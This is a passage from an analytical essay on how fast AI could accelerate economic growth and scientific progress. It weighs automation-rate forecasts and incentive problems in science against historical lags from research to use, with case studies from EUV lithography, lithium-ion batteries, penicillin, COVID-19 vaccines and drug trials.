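Peter McCluskey makes a simpler objection on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He thinks the disagreement is almost entirely about when robots will match a typical person at general physical work, which he expects around 2030. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still do some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, or helping a dementia patient through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will do better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in a newer run of Jones's fastest scenario.

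In the model, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, it would take about 170 years for the human share to fall to 1%. At 4% a year, the rate in the computer industry, it would take more than 70 years. The model's simulations reach 1% somewhat sooner because automation speeds up over time. But to reach 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year.

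This assumption about the pace of automation produces most of the gap between the forecasts. Jones and Tonetti give a rough test for whether growth in their model explodes:

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / economic growth rate

Growth explodes if Φ (phi) is above 1. Φ is almost exactly 1 in the slower case, where people improve by 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7%, and the economy grows by 3% including population growth. Setting σ anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 gives a Φ between 0.8 and 1.3, while raising the automation rate to 4% gives about 2.1. So σ determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back growth, and the automation rate determines for how long. McCluskey says that once machines can do all of those tasks, the remaining limits will be things like energy.

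McCluskey is right that the model's data can't show much effect from recent AI, because they end between 2017 and 2023. His main evidence for a faster pace is the research group METR's finding that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks. Those tasks are done on a computer, and he assumes the trend will carry over to physical work. Many of the humanoid robots in factories in 2026 are slower than the workers beside them, so their performance doesn't yet support a date as early as 2030.

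McCluskey also argues that people could keep doing some tasks, such as dementia care, without slowing industrial expansion. That may be true of factories and power plants, but Jones and Tonetti forecast income, which includes everything people pay for. Factory goods would make up a smaller share of income as they became cheaper, just as farm products have, so industry could grow as fast as McCluskey expects while income per person grew much more slowly.

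Jones concedes that growth might eventually accelerate a great deal. In his essay he calls this "distinctly possible", and he summed up his May talk with "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He and McCluskey mainly disagree about whether automating the last weak links will take years or decades.

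### More papers without more progress

Even if AI could do every task in research, science might not speed up. Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that scientific institutions reward the wrong output. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they find no measure of actual progress that rose with it. Apart from Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity, they rely on four findings:

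- **Disruptive papers.** Papers that lead later researchers to stop citing earlier work make up a shrinking share of the total, and their number has stayed roughly constant. Changing citation habits might explain some of this, and the measure doesn't count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive.
- **New phrases.** The number of different phrases in the titles of papers rose until the early 2000s and has since fallen. This is a crude measure, because a field can make discoveries without inventing new terms.
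- **Scientists' opinions.** Researchers who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. That suggests steady progress up to the 1980s, at a much higher cost.
- **Age of prize-winning work.** In 1970, about 90% of the papers behind that year's Nobel prizes were less than twenty years old. By 2015 it was 50%. Either major discoveries have become rarer or committees take longer to recognise them.

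Together, these findings show fairly convincingly that each paper and each researcher now contributes less. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it is less clear whether total progress has slowed, and these findings don't show that it has.

They suspect that the number of papers is part of the cause. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, and when thousands appear, most readers stick to the ones that are already widely cited, so an unusual idea is likely to go unnoticed. Universities also hire and promote people partly by counting their papers, which makes it risky to spend years on a difficult problem. Biomedical researchers, for example, have increasingly tended to experiment on molecules that are already well known.

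If this is right, AI that makes papers easier to write would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

People who expect a small speed-up also expect AI to add errors. Machine learning had already led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before generative AI was common. A review of over 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19 found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. Such mistakes are hard to catch because peer reviewers don't normally check a paper's code. Researchers who build on a false result lose time that they can't recover by writing papers faster.

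AI might also help scientists hold on to a bad theory for longer. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre predicted the planets' positions accurately by adding more and more small circles to the orbits. Making those predictions more accurate wouldn't have given them the simpler explanation they needed. An AI trained only to predict could likewise give researchers accurate predictions without a better explanation.

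If discoveries are getting harder to make, the extra research may have kept progress steady rather than slowed it. Narayanan and Kapoor think increasing difficulty can explain only part of the slowdown, because new fields such as genetics keep opening up with easier problems. But their evidence can't separate the two explanations, since either one would lead to more papers for each important discovery.

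The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could also read the papers. Their explanation depends on limited human attention, and an AI system could go through every paper in a field, check the code and find unusual results that everyone missed. They accept some of this. They mention projects that use AI to find errors in published papers, and they have built tests for AI agents that try to reproduce results. But they think such tools will do much good only if journals and funders reward people for checking work as well as producing it.

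Their argument is also weaker for engineering than for academic science. A company whose product fails loses customers, so it has a strong reason to find its mistakes, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out about commercial software. Engineers could keep improving batteries or engines quickly while journals filled with unreliable papers. They would suffer later, if they needed results from basic research and couldn't tell which to trust.

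### Evidence that would count against each argument

Weak links would slow research even if universities and journals rewarded the right work, because people would still have to do the tasks machines couldn't. If machines could do every task, bad incentives would still slow research for as long as institutions kept rewarding the number of papers. Adding more AI helps a little when weak links are the problem, but it could do harm when the problem is bad incentives.

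Jones and Tonetti's model produces fast growth once machines have taken over almost every task, so fast growth alone wouldn't refute it. Evidence against weak links would be income per person growing by 5% a year or more for several years while people still did much of the essential work. If growth took off in the 2030s because robots could rewire buildings and care for patients, weak links could still be real, but the slower simulation would have greatly overestimated how long they last.

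Computers' share of income might give an earlier sign. If it rose for many years while computing kept getting cheaper, either tasks would be easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti assume, or machines would be taking over new tasks unusually fast. A short rise wouldn't be enough evidence, since the share also rose in the late 1990s and then fell.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much weaker if AI greatly increased the number of papers in a field and reliable discoveries rose too, without any reform of journals or hiring. The discoveries would have to be reproducible by other laboratories or lead to treatments that work in trials. More papers or citations alone wouldn't be evidence against the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to produce both.

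## How long research has taken to reach use

New research speeds up progress only after people start using the results. If that takes twenty years, a burst of discoveries in the 2030s would do little for living standards before the 2050s. Published estimates of this lag range from about six years to more than forty, mainly because the studies use different start and end points.

### From a finding to a patent or product

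The shortest estimates count only the time until a patent or a first sale. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed 76 large American manufacturers about the products and processes they introduced between 1975 and 1985. According to the firms' research executives, about 11% of the new products would have arrived at least a year later, or not at all, without academic research from the previous 15 years. The share was 27% in drugs and 1% in oil. On average, the first sale of these innovations came about seven years after the last academic finding the firm needed.

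Measuring the lag from the last finding leaves out the years between earlier findings and that one, and the 15-year limit excludes any longer lag. The limit may not have distorted the average much, since an earlier study by Gellman without such a limit found an average lag of 7.2 years for innovations introduced between 1953 and 1973. But Mansfield cautions that the two sets of data aren't fully comparable.

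The lag also varied widely between firms. In Mansfield's data, it was about 0.4 years longer for each extra billion dollars of annual sales. Metals firms took almost six years longer than other firms of the same size, but that estimate is uncertain because only six metals firms took part.

The economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who models weak links) used patents instead of executives' estimates. *Tracing the links between basic research and real-world applications* (Jones and Ahmadpoor, 2017) describes how they searched 4.8 million American patents and 32 million scientific papers for chains of citations. A patent might cite a paper directly, or cite a newer paper that cites the older one. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% were connected to a later patent through some chain, and 61% of patents were connected to an earlier paper.

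*The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Madhusoodanan, 2017) reports that papers cited directly by a patent had appeared about six years before the patent application on average. When the link was indirect, the gap was typically up to 20 years. The six-year average is close to Mansfield's seven years, but the two figures measure different intervals. An invention may need years of development after the patent application, and a patent can cite a paper that its inventor never needed.

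### From research spending to productivity

Economists find longer lags when they measure the effect of research on a whole industry, because a new product has to spread before it affects the statistics. In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, James Adams (1990) counted the papers published in each science and used the number of scientists in each American manufacturing industry to estimate how much of that knowledge the industry could absorb. Academic science took about 20 years to affect an industry's productivity, and about 30 years when it arrived through other industries. More applied academic fields, such as engineering, took ten years or less.

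Farming has unusually long records. *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) summarises a study that compared public spending on American farm research since 1890 with farm productivity in 48 states from 1949 to 2002. The effect of a year's spending was greatest about 24 years later, and most of it was over within 35 years.

The example of a new crop variety helps explain why the lag is so long. Breeders need five to ten years or more to produce the variety, and farmers can take another five to ten years to adopt it. Alston and colleagues therefore expect the benefits of a typical variety to peak 15 to 25 years after research begins.

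The 24-year figure is uncertain because it depends on the form of the model. When the researchers used plain amounts instead of logarithms, the peak moved to year 13. They preferred the logarithmic version because it performed better in statistical tests and agreed with what they already believed about research. That choice is reasonable, but the data alone don't settle the length of the lag.

Economists who study industrial research often assume that research has its greatest effect in the year a company pays for it, and that the effect then fades by about 15% a year. At that rate, less than half remains after five years and less than a fifth after ten. Alston and colleagues call the assumption implausible even for the most applied industrial research, because it leaves no time to develop a product or persuade anyone to buy it.

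In a later review of evidence from farming and other industries, Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023) again favoured longer lags. The most recent test, *R&D lags in economic models* (Wang, Alston and Pardey, 2025), rejects the usual industrial models in favour of one in which the effects of research last 50 years. But it uses data from American farming, so the case for equally long lags in other industries is weaker.

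### Medicine, energy and adoption across countries

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviews 23 papers on delays in getting medical research to patients. Several estimates were near 17 years, the figure people often quote, but they covered different parts of the process, so their agreement means little. One well-known version of the figure adds up delays that separate studies measured, from the submission of a paper to the routine use of its findings.

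In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) followed a range of energy technologies from invention to widespread use. This took from about 20 years to almost 70, depending on the technology.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 166 countries adopted each of 15 technologies from the last two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. That average includes poor countries and old technologies such as steamships, and newer technologies have spread faster, so it is a poor guide to how soon a rich country would adopt a new product today.

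The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Innovations by 76 American firms, 1975–85 | Last academic finding needed | First sale | About 7 years on average |
| Jones and Ahmadpoor; Madhusoodanan | 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers | Publication of a paper | Application for a patent that cites it | About 6 years on average for direct citations |
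| Adams | American manufacturing industries | Publication of academic research | Effect on an industry's productivity | About 20 years, or 30 through other industries |
| Alston and colleagues | American farm research since 1890 | Year of spending | Greatest effect on farm productivity | 24 years, or 13 in another version of the model |
| Morris and colleagues | 23 papers on medical research | Varies | Varies | Often about 17 years |
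| Gross and colleagues | Energy technologies | Invention | Widespread use | 20 to almost 70 years |
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 technologies in 166 countries | Invention | Adoption in a country | 45 years on average |

Even for a single technology, the measured time from research to use can vary greatly depending on which events mark the start and end. According to the National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014), experiments that the geneticist George Shull began in 1906 led to hybrid corn. A researcher in Connecticut proposed a practical way to produce the seed in 1918, and farmers in Iowa began to plant it in the early 1930s. By the 1940s, more than two-thirds of American farmers were using it.

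About 13 years passed between the 1918 proposal and the first use by farmers, and more than 30 between Shull's first experiments and use by most farmers. Mansfield's survey would not have counted Shull's early experiments, because they took place more than 15 years before the product arrived.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

How to measure the delay was also central to a dispute in the 1960s over whether new technology depends on basic research. In Project Hindsight, the US Defense Department sent teams of specialists to find out what had made twenty recent military systems better than their predecessors. The systems included the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and two naval mines. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969), describes 710 "events", each a new idea and the work to test it.

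Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, summarised the results in the journal *Science* in 1967. They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science, meaning research without a particular use in view.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's undirected research, responded with its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), or TRACES. The study followed five innovations back to their origins: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic materials called ferrites, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping molecules in a frozen solid. It concluded that all five began with undirected research, which made up about 70% of the events in its histories.

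The Hindsight teams counted only work done after 1945, so they looked back about twenty years, while the TRACES teams went back as far as the 1850s. In the TRACES histories, researchers had finished 70% of the undirected work at least twenty years before the innovation appeared. A team with Hindsight's limit would have missed that 70%.

Hindsight also left out any knowledge used in both the new weapons and the old ones, such as the laws of motion. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that their results didn't call into question the value of undirected science over fifty years or more.

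The length of the look-back explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Out of every 100 events the TRACES teams found, 70 were undirected research, and about 21 of those 70 fell within the last twenty years. If the teams had also stopped at twenty years, undirected research would still have made up 21 of 51 events, or about 41%, even if the other 30 events had all fallen within that period. Hindsight's figure was 0.3%.

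The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining gap. Hindsight covered improvements to existing weapons, while TRACES mostly covered new kinds of product, which are more likely to depend on recent discoveries. The two projects also classified research differently, and each TRACES team used its own judgement. Both agencies reached conclusions that suited their budgets, which is a reason for caution about both sets of classifications.

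Another weakness of counting events is that a minor improvement counts as much as a major discovery. The final Project Hindsight report names transistor technology as one of four groups of scientific events on which many of the weapons relied, and says that people who knew nothing about the quantum theory of solids could hardly have invented the transistor. So undirected science's 0.3% share of events doesn't mean that it contributed only 0.3% of the improvement.

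### How long engineers could use existing science

Project Hindsight is good evidence that engineers can improve existing products for about twenty years with very little new undirected science. But the engineers in the study did need a great deal of new technical knowledge. About 41% of the events for the Lance missile, and 60% for the Minuteman II, took place after development had started.

Officials had approved Lance, the C-141 transport aircraft and the Bullpup missile after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. The teams found that these assurances were wrong. According to the report, the designers had extrapolated too optimistically from their experience. Forecasts of how quickly AI could turn known physics into products could easily be too optimistic for the same reason.

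The TRACES histories give a rough idea of how long the existing stock of science would last. Suppose all undirected research stopped today and future innovations were like the five in the study. The table shows how much of the undirected research behind an innovation would already be finished, depending on when the innovation was due.

| Innovation due in | Undirected research already finished |
|---|---|
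| 10 years | 85% |
| 20 years | 70% |
| 30 years | 30% |

The missing research could matter more than these percentages suggest, because a product may be impossible without one particular finding. If AI made engineering ten times faster, engineers would be ready in three years to work on products otherwise due in thirty, but most of the undirected research behind those products wouldn't exist yet. Basic research would have to speed up as well, or engineers would have to learn what they needed by building and testing.

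This is a problem only if basic research as a whole ends. The pill depended on research into hormones, and ferrites on research into magnetic materials. Scientists could continue both kinds of work without finding any new particles or forces. The electron microscope depended more directly on fundamental physics, because nobody could have designed it before physicists discovered the electron.

### How tracing studies can mislead

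People who trace a technology back to the research behind it usually start with one that succeeded, so they miss research that led nowhere or hasn't reached use yet. Fusion power, for example, can't count towards the average delay until somebody sells electricity from a fusion plant.

Patent data have a similar gap. Jones and Ahmadpoor used patents granted up to 2015, so a paper from 2010 could have a lag of at most about five years. Both gaps make typical lags look shorter than they are. Leaving out failures also makes innovation look easier, because engineers spend time and money on designs that don't work before they find one that does.

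Researchers also choose the starting point after they know the outcome. Jones and Ahmadpoor use GPS as an example of a technology with roots in apparently useless mathematics. Its history could begin in 1854, when Bernhard Riemann presented the geometry that Einstein later used, in 1915 with general relativity, or in 1973, when the Defense Department approved the project. The first GPS satellite went up in 1978, so the lag is 124, 63 or five years, depending on the starting point.

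The 124-year figure can help someone decide whether to fund mathematics, but it is very weak evidence of how much AI could have shortened the development of GPS, because work on satellite navigation had not begun in 1854.

The same difficulty affects gradual improvements. Alston and colleagues list 133 ancestors of Pioneer 2375, a wheat variety released in 1989. Breeders had developed or discovered almost a quarter of them before 1920. Farmers were already growing the older varieties, so the breeders' work had been useful for decades before Pioneer 2375 was bred.

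### Typical lags and a century in a decade

When companies can use a finding fairly directly, a first product typically follows in five to ten years. Hindsight's figures are similar. Basic research aimed at a particular military problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took twenty years or more. Widespread use has usually taken decades. These figures all describe research done by people, and most come from technologies that succeeded.

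In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, a century of progress takes five and a half years, but that figure includes no delay between research and its use. The lag therefore matters a great deal for their forecast. The table shows how long the same progress would take if every result needed a fixed time to affect productivity.

| Time from research to productivity | Time for a century of progress |
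|---|---|
| No delay | About 5½ years |
| 4½ years | About 10 years |
| 7 years | About 12 years |
| 24 years | Almost 30 years |

Fitting a century of progress into a decade therefore requires a lag of no more than about four and a half years, even if research effort grows fivefold every year. In practice, some results reach use much sooner than others, and software companies can often send an improvement to their customers within days. But the seven-year lag Mansfield found would be too long, and it covers only the time to the first sale.

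Lags can shorten. In Mexico, the wheat breeder Norman Borlaug cut the time to develop a new variety from about ten years to five by growing two crops a year in different climates. Alston and colleagues also report that the average age of the wheat varieties on American farms fell from about 33 years in the 1920s to 13 by the 1960s, which suggests that farmers were replacing old varieties much sooner.

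### Years when nobody was working

A long lag may include years when nobody was doing the work, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the work was difficult. The National Research Council describes a type of strong glass that originated in 1953, when a faulty furnace at the American company Corning accidentally overheated a sample. Corning introduced a strengthened glass in 1961 but couldn't find a steady market and shelved the project in 1971. In 2007 Apple needed thin, tough glass for the iPhone and reportedly gave Corning six weeks to supply it.

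The iPhone came 54 years after the accident, and the project was shelved for 36 of those years. Faster research wouldn't have shortened this lag. If Corning's chemists had worked ten times faster, the glass would have been ready by about 1955, still more than fifty years before the iPhone.

In other cases, the project stops because the money runs out. Osamu Shimomura was studying a glowing jellyfish protein in 1962, and in the 1980s Douglas Prasher wanted to use it to make other proteins visible inside cells. Prasher copied the gene but ran out of funding before he could try this. He shared the gene with other scientists, who turned it into a standard tool in biology. An AI system that made the experiments cheaper might have helped Prasher finish, but he would still have needed a laboratory.

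A short lag can also involve a lot of work. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb about six and a half years later, in July 1945. That lag is slightly shorter than the average in Mansfield's survey, but the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

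## How much of the delay more work could remove

Some delays, like the decades when Corning's glass was shelved, had little to do with research. Others consisted mostly of design work and experiments, which AI systems might speed up a great deal. One way to tell them apart is to trace what people were doing over the history of a few technologies. Extreme ultraviolet lithography and the lithium-ion battery took decades to reach most of their users. Penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines went into mass production quickly once governments urgently wanted them.

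### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Shorter wavelengths print finer features. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the light chipmakers used before. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about two-thirds of the light, so about 2% is left after ten reflections. The light source therefore has to be very powerful.

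Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first EUV images in 1986. The first products with chips made with EUV lithography went on sale in 2019. The main events in VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024) fall into three periods.

| Years | What people did | What slowed them down |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1997 | Small teams printed test patterns and improved the mirrors | Disbelief and a shortage of money |
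| 1997–2010 | Industry groups developed the parts, and the Dutch company ASML built the first machines | Hard engineering problems, and an older technology that kept improving |
| 2010–2019 | Engineers made the light source stronger, and chipmakers learned to use the machines | Repeated building and testing |

Few people worked on EUV in the first period because few believed in it. Kinoshita worked with about five others (Hecht 2023, *Hiroo Kinoshita*). In 1986, when Bell Labs asked the US government for support, a reviewer replied that nobody would ever need to print features as small as 0.1 microns on silicon. In 1997, after the Department of Energy had stopped funding its EUV programme, Intel and its partners committed $250 million to the department's laboratories and gained the help of more than 100 researchers.

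The industry groups of the late 1990s expected a commercial machine to take at least six years to develop. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme in 1997, predicted volume production in 2006. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) reports that he later admitted he had been off by 13 years. Part of the delay came from weaker demand, because engineers found ways to print much finer features with the old 193-nanometre light. But Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* calls the light source by far the main reason why production didn't start around 2010.

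The light source in an EUV lithography machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, turning them into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. The machine needs about 200 watts of this light to process 100 wafers an hour. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, by Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, describes how engineers at ASML and its supplier Cymer reached that power.

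| Date | Change to the design | EUV power |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Each droplet triggers the laser by reflecting light back into it | 10 watts |
| 2011–2012 | A separate small laser shapes the pulse before amplifiers strengthen it | 30 watts |
| 2013 | A weak first pulse spreads out the droplet before the main pulse | 50 watts |
| From 2014 | The product version gets a fourth amplifier and mirrors that cope better with heat | 40 watts, later 100 |
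| 2015–2016 | A better starting laser and stronger amplifiers | 210 watts |

Between 2011 and 2013, the laser power reaching the droplets rose by half, from 8 to 12 kilowatts, while the share of it converted into EUV light tripled, from 0.8% to 2.5%. So most of the gain came from understanding the plasma better, and AI systems with a good simulation of the plasma might have suggested spreading the droplets years earlier.

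But the engineers also learned a lot from results they didn't expect. They were once stuck at 80 watts and spent about a year going back to basics and collecting new data (Wolff Zatezalo, 2021, *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award*). New measurements led them to the answer, and the power soon doubled to 160 watts. Earlier, the American researchers had compared six candidate light sources every six months. They ranked the tin plasma last at first, and only experiments persuaded them it was the best.

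Slow prototypes also slowed learning. The first prototype, in 2006, took more than 21 hours to expose a single wafer, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*. A production machine can expose about 2,600 in the same time. Chipmakers saved some years by starting to develop their own processes on 10-watt machines, five to seven years before machines fit for mass production were ready.

More money and better design might have made the whole development about 2.5 times faster. If serious funding had arrived in 1990 instead of 1997, and Benschop's nine-year schedule had been realistic, EUV chips would have gone on sale in 1999, after 13 years of development instead of 33. The estimate is generous, because the schedule left little room for surprises. Chipmakers would also have had little use for EUV in 1999, since they could still print everything they needed with the older light.

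### The lithium-ion battery

A lithium-ion battery stores energy by moving lithium ions in and out of its electrodes, whose crystal structure stays intact. Stanley Whittingham patented an early version at the oil company Exxon in 1974, during the energy crisis. One of its electrodes was lithium metal, and Exxon abandoned the battery after it caught fire, according to Legal Planet's *Battery Technology and EVs* (2024). In 1979 John Goodenough patented a cobalt oxide electrode that doubled the battery's energy. Akira Yoshino replaced the lithium metal with carbon in 1985, and Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991.

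Much of the time between 1974 and 1985 went to rechargeable batteries with lithium metal, an approach that didn't work. Companies tried to sell at least four kinds, and all four failed. *History of the lithium-ion battery* explains that one had to charge for several hours or its lithium electrode wore out too soon. Carbon was a plausible alternative to lithium metal quite early, since another group was already studying graphite electrodes around the time of Goodenough's patent. An AI system that knew about both Goodenough's work and the graphite research might well have combined them before Yoshino did.

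The combination would still have needed testing. If a battery takes eight hours to charge and discharge fully, a 500-cycle test takes 167 days. A laboratory with enough equipment can test a thousand recipes at once, but if the results of each round determine what to try next, four rounds take almost two years.

If researchers had found the carbon electrode within two years of Whittingham's patent instead of 11, and the six years from Yoshino's patent to Sony's launch had stayed the same, the battery would have gone on sale after eight years instead of 17. Halving those six years as well would have cut the total to five. Better design could therefore have made this part of the history two to three and a half times faster.

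Cars took much longer. Exxon wanted the battery for cars in the 1970s, according to InsideEVs' *Lithium ion battery revolution*, but it wasn't ready. Sony first used it in its Handycam camcorder, whose buyers would pay extra for a lighter battery. Battery Technology reports that Nissan put lithium-ion batteries in a limited-edition electric car in 1998, and that its mass-market Leaf didn't arrive until 2010. In the meantime, sales of camcorders, phones and laptops paid for factories, and batteries became cheaper as production grew. More engineers could have found some of the savings sooner, but they couldn't have replaced the years of sales that led companies to build larger factories. A government could have replaced those sales by buying the batteries itself.

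### Wartime penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, when mould contaminated one of his dishes of bacteria. He published the finding the next year, but few people noticed. Penicillin was also unstable and hard to separate from the mould, which made it look unpromising as a drug, according to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*. *Building a bio-based industry in the Middle East* attributes much of the delay to a belief that chemists would learn to synthesise it, so nobody would need to grow mould on an industrial scale.

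Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper in 1938 while searching old publications. He and Howard Florey then purified enough penicillin to treat a few patients. In June 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, to ask for help with production.

*The Discovery of Penicillin* describes the improvements that followed. A researcher suggested growing the mould in corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of making starch, which greatly increased the yield. Charles Thom, the US Department of Agriculture's main expert on moulds, had about 1,000 strains in his collection, but only one besides Fleming's made penicillin. Researchers eventually found a strain that produced six times as much as Fleming's, on a mouldy cantaloupe from a market.

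More thinking would have removed some of the delay, but nobody in 1941 could have worked out by reasoning alone which fruit carried the best mould for making penicillin. Researchers had to collect samples and test them. Extra staff could easily divide up this kind of search, since testing one mould doesn't depend on the result for another.

The US government brought in more than twenty companies, which shared technical information. Doctors began trials on wounded soldiers in 1943 while companies were still increasing production. The aim was to have enough penicillin for the D-Day landings of June 1944, three years after Florey's trip. Britain had the same knowledge, but *Alexander Fleming* points out that shortages of workers and raw materials held back its production. Much of the American speed therefore depended on factories and labour.

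Companies also had a head start from earlier work on other moulds. Pfizer had been growing a mould to make citric acid since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*, so it already knew how to keep one alive in large vats. The main methods for producing penicillin could therefore have been ready much earlier. If researchers had taken up Fleming's paper at once and needed six years, as they did from Chain's search to D-Day, penicillin would have been widely available by about 1935. It would have taken six years from the paper instead of 15, which is roughly two and a half times as fast.

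Hardly anyone was working on penicillin during most of those lost years. An AI system that reads every new paper and picks out neglected findings could shorten such gaps, if someone then pays for the experiments.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

Traditional vaccine development takes about 10 to 15 years, according to *COVID-19 vaccines*. In 2020, getting from the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to the first American authorisation took 11 months. The dates below come from *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*, *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* and *Primum Non Nocere*.

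| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Scientists publish the sequence of the virus | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and a US government institute finish designing their mRNA vaccine | 3 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer gets Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| 23 April | The first volunteer gets Oxford's vaccine | 104 |
| 11 December | The United States authorises the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech | 336 |
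| 29 July 2021 | Oxford and its partners announce the billionth dose of their vaccine | 566 |

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within three days, less than 1% of the time to authorisation. Even a perfect AI designer could have saved at most three days. Almost all of the remaining time went into making the first doses, testing them in people and reviewing the results.

The designers could work so quickly because they had done most of the thinking beforehand. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that small companies had worked on mRNA for more than a decade. Research on the related viruses SARS and MERS had also shown which viral protein to target. Measured from the start of the mRNA work, the vaccines took well over ten years to develop, much like other vaccines.

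*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) lists four ways to shorten medical research: spending more, doing steps in parallel, taking more risk and improving procedures. COVID-19 vaccine developers used all four. The American company Inovio, for example, started its first human trial while animal studies were still under way. An Australian laboratory that ran animal tests for two teams finished the work in a couple of months, when it normally takes one to two years.

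Money also let governments back many candidates at once. About 90% of vaccine candidates normally fail. If each has a 10% chance and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^n

for n candidates. That is 65% for ten candidates and 96% for thirty. The chances weren't really independent, because most of the leading vaccines targeted the same protein, so the true figures were less favourable if that protein was a poor choice. But developers who try thirty candidates together don't have to wait for one to fail before starting the next.

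Governments also paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. More of this could have saved further time. *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine* cites a model in which factories on standby could have released a billion doses of the Oxford vaccine by the end of May 2020. The first volunteer had received the vaccine only five weeks earlier, so most of those doses would have sat in storage until the trials finished, unless regulators had accepted a much greater risk.

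### One new drug, stage by stage

Most drugs are developed without the urgency of a pandemic. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives average durations for successful drugs between 2011 and 2020. Phase I trials, which mainly test safety and dose, took 2.3 years. Phase II trials, which test whether the drug seems to work, took 3.6 years. Larger phase III trials to confirm the benefit took 3.3 years, and the regulator's review took 1.3 years, for a total of 10.5 years.

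The earlier stages vary more in length. If discovering a drug takes four years and laboratory and animal tests take another year and a half, the whole process takes 16 years. Trials then take up 57% of that time, which fits the estimate in *Trends in clinical development timeframes for antiviral drugs launched in the UK* that they may account for more than half.

Most drugs that enter trials fail. According to the American biotechnology trade association BIO, 52% of drugs passed phase I in the same decade, 29% of those passed phase II, 58% of those passed phase III, and regulators approved 91% of those that passed all three. Multiplying these rates gives about 8 approved drugs for every 100 that enter trials.

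AI could change the time and the success rate separately. In the table, each row keeps the changes above it.

| Change | Years for one successful drug | Approved drugs per 100 entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 8 |
| Discovery takes no time | 12 | 8 |
| Failure rates halve at every stage | 12 | 37 |
| Each later trial phase starts when the one before is half finished | 9 | 37 |

Instant discovery makes developing one drug only 1.3 times faster. Halving the failure rates doesn't shorten development, but it produces more than four times as many drugs. Overlapping the trial phases saves three years, because phase II starts after 1.15 years and phase III starts 1.8 years later. All three changes together make developing one drug about 1.8 times faster.

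Failures affect how long patients wait for a disease to become treatable. If companies tested one candidate at a time until one succeeded, the trials and reviews would take about 60 years on average at today's failure rates, and about 19 years if those rates were halved. Companies usually test several candidates at once, which shortens the wait, but the number of failures still greatly affects the wait for diseases where each attempt depends on lessons from the last.

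Fewer failures would also make overlapping trials cheaper. A company that starts phase III before phase II ends wastes that early work if phase II fails, which now happens 71% of the time. Halving the failure rate would reduce that risk to about 35%. Drugs designed with AI are already in trials, but there are too few results so far to tell how much less often they fail.

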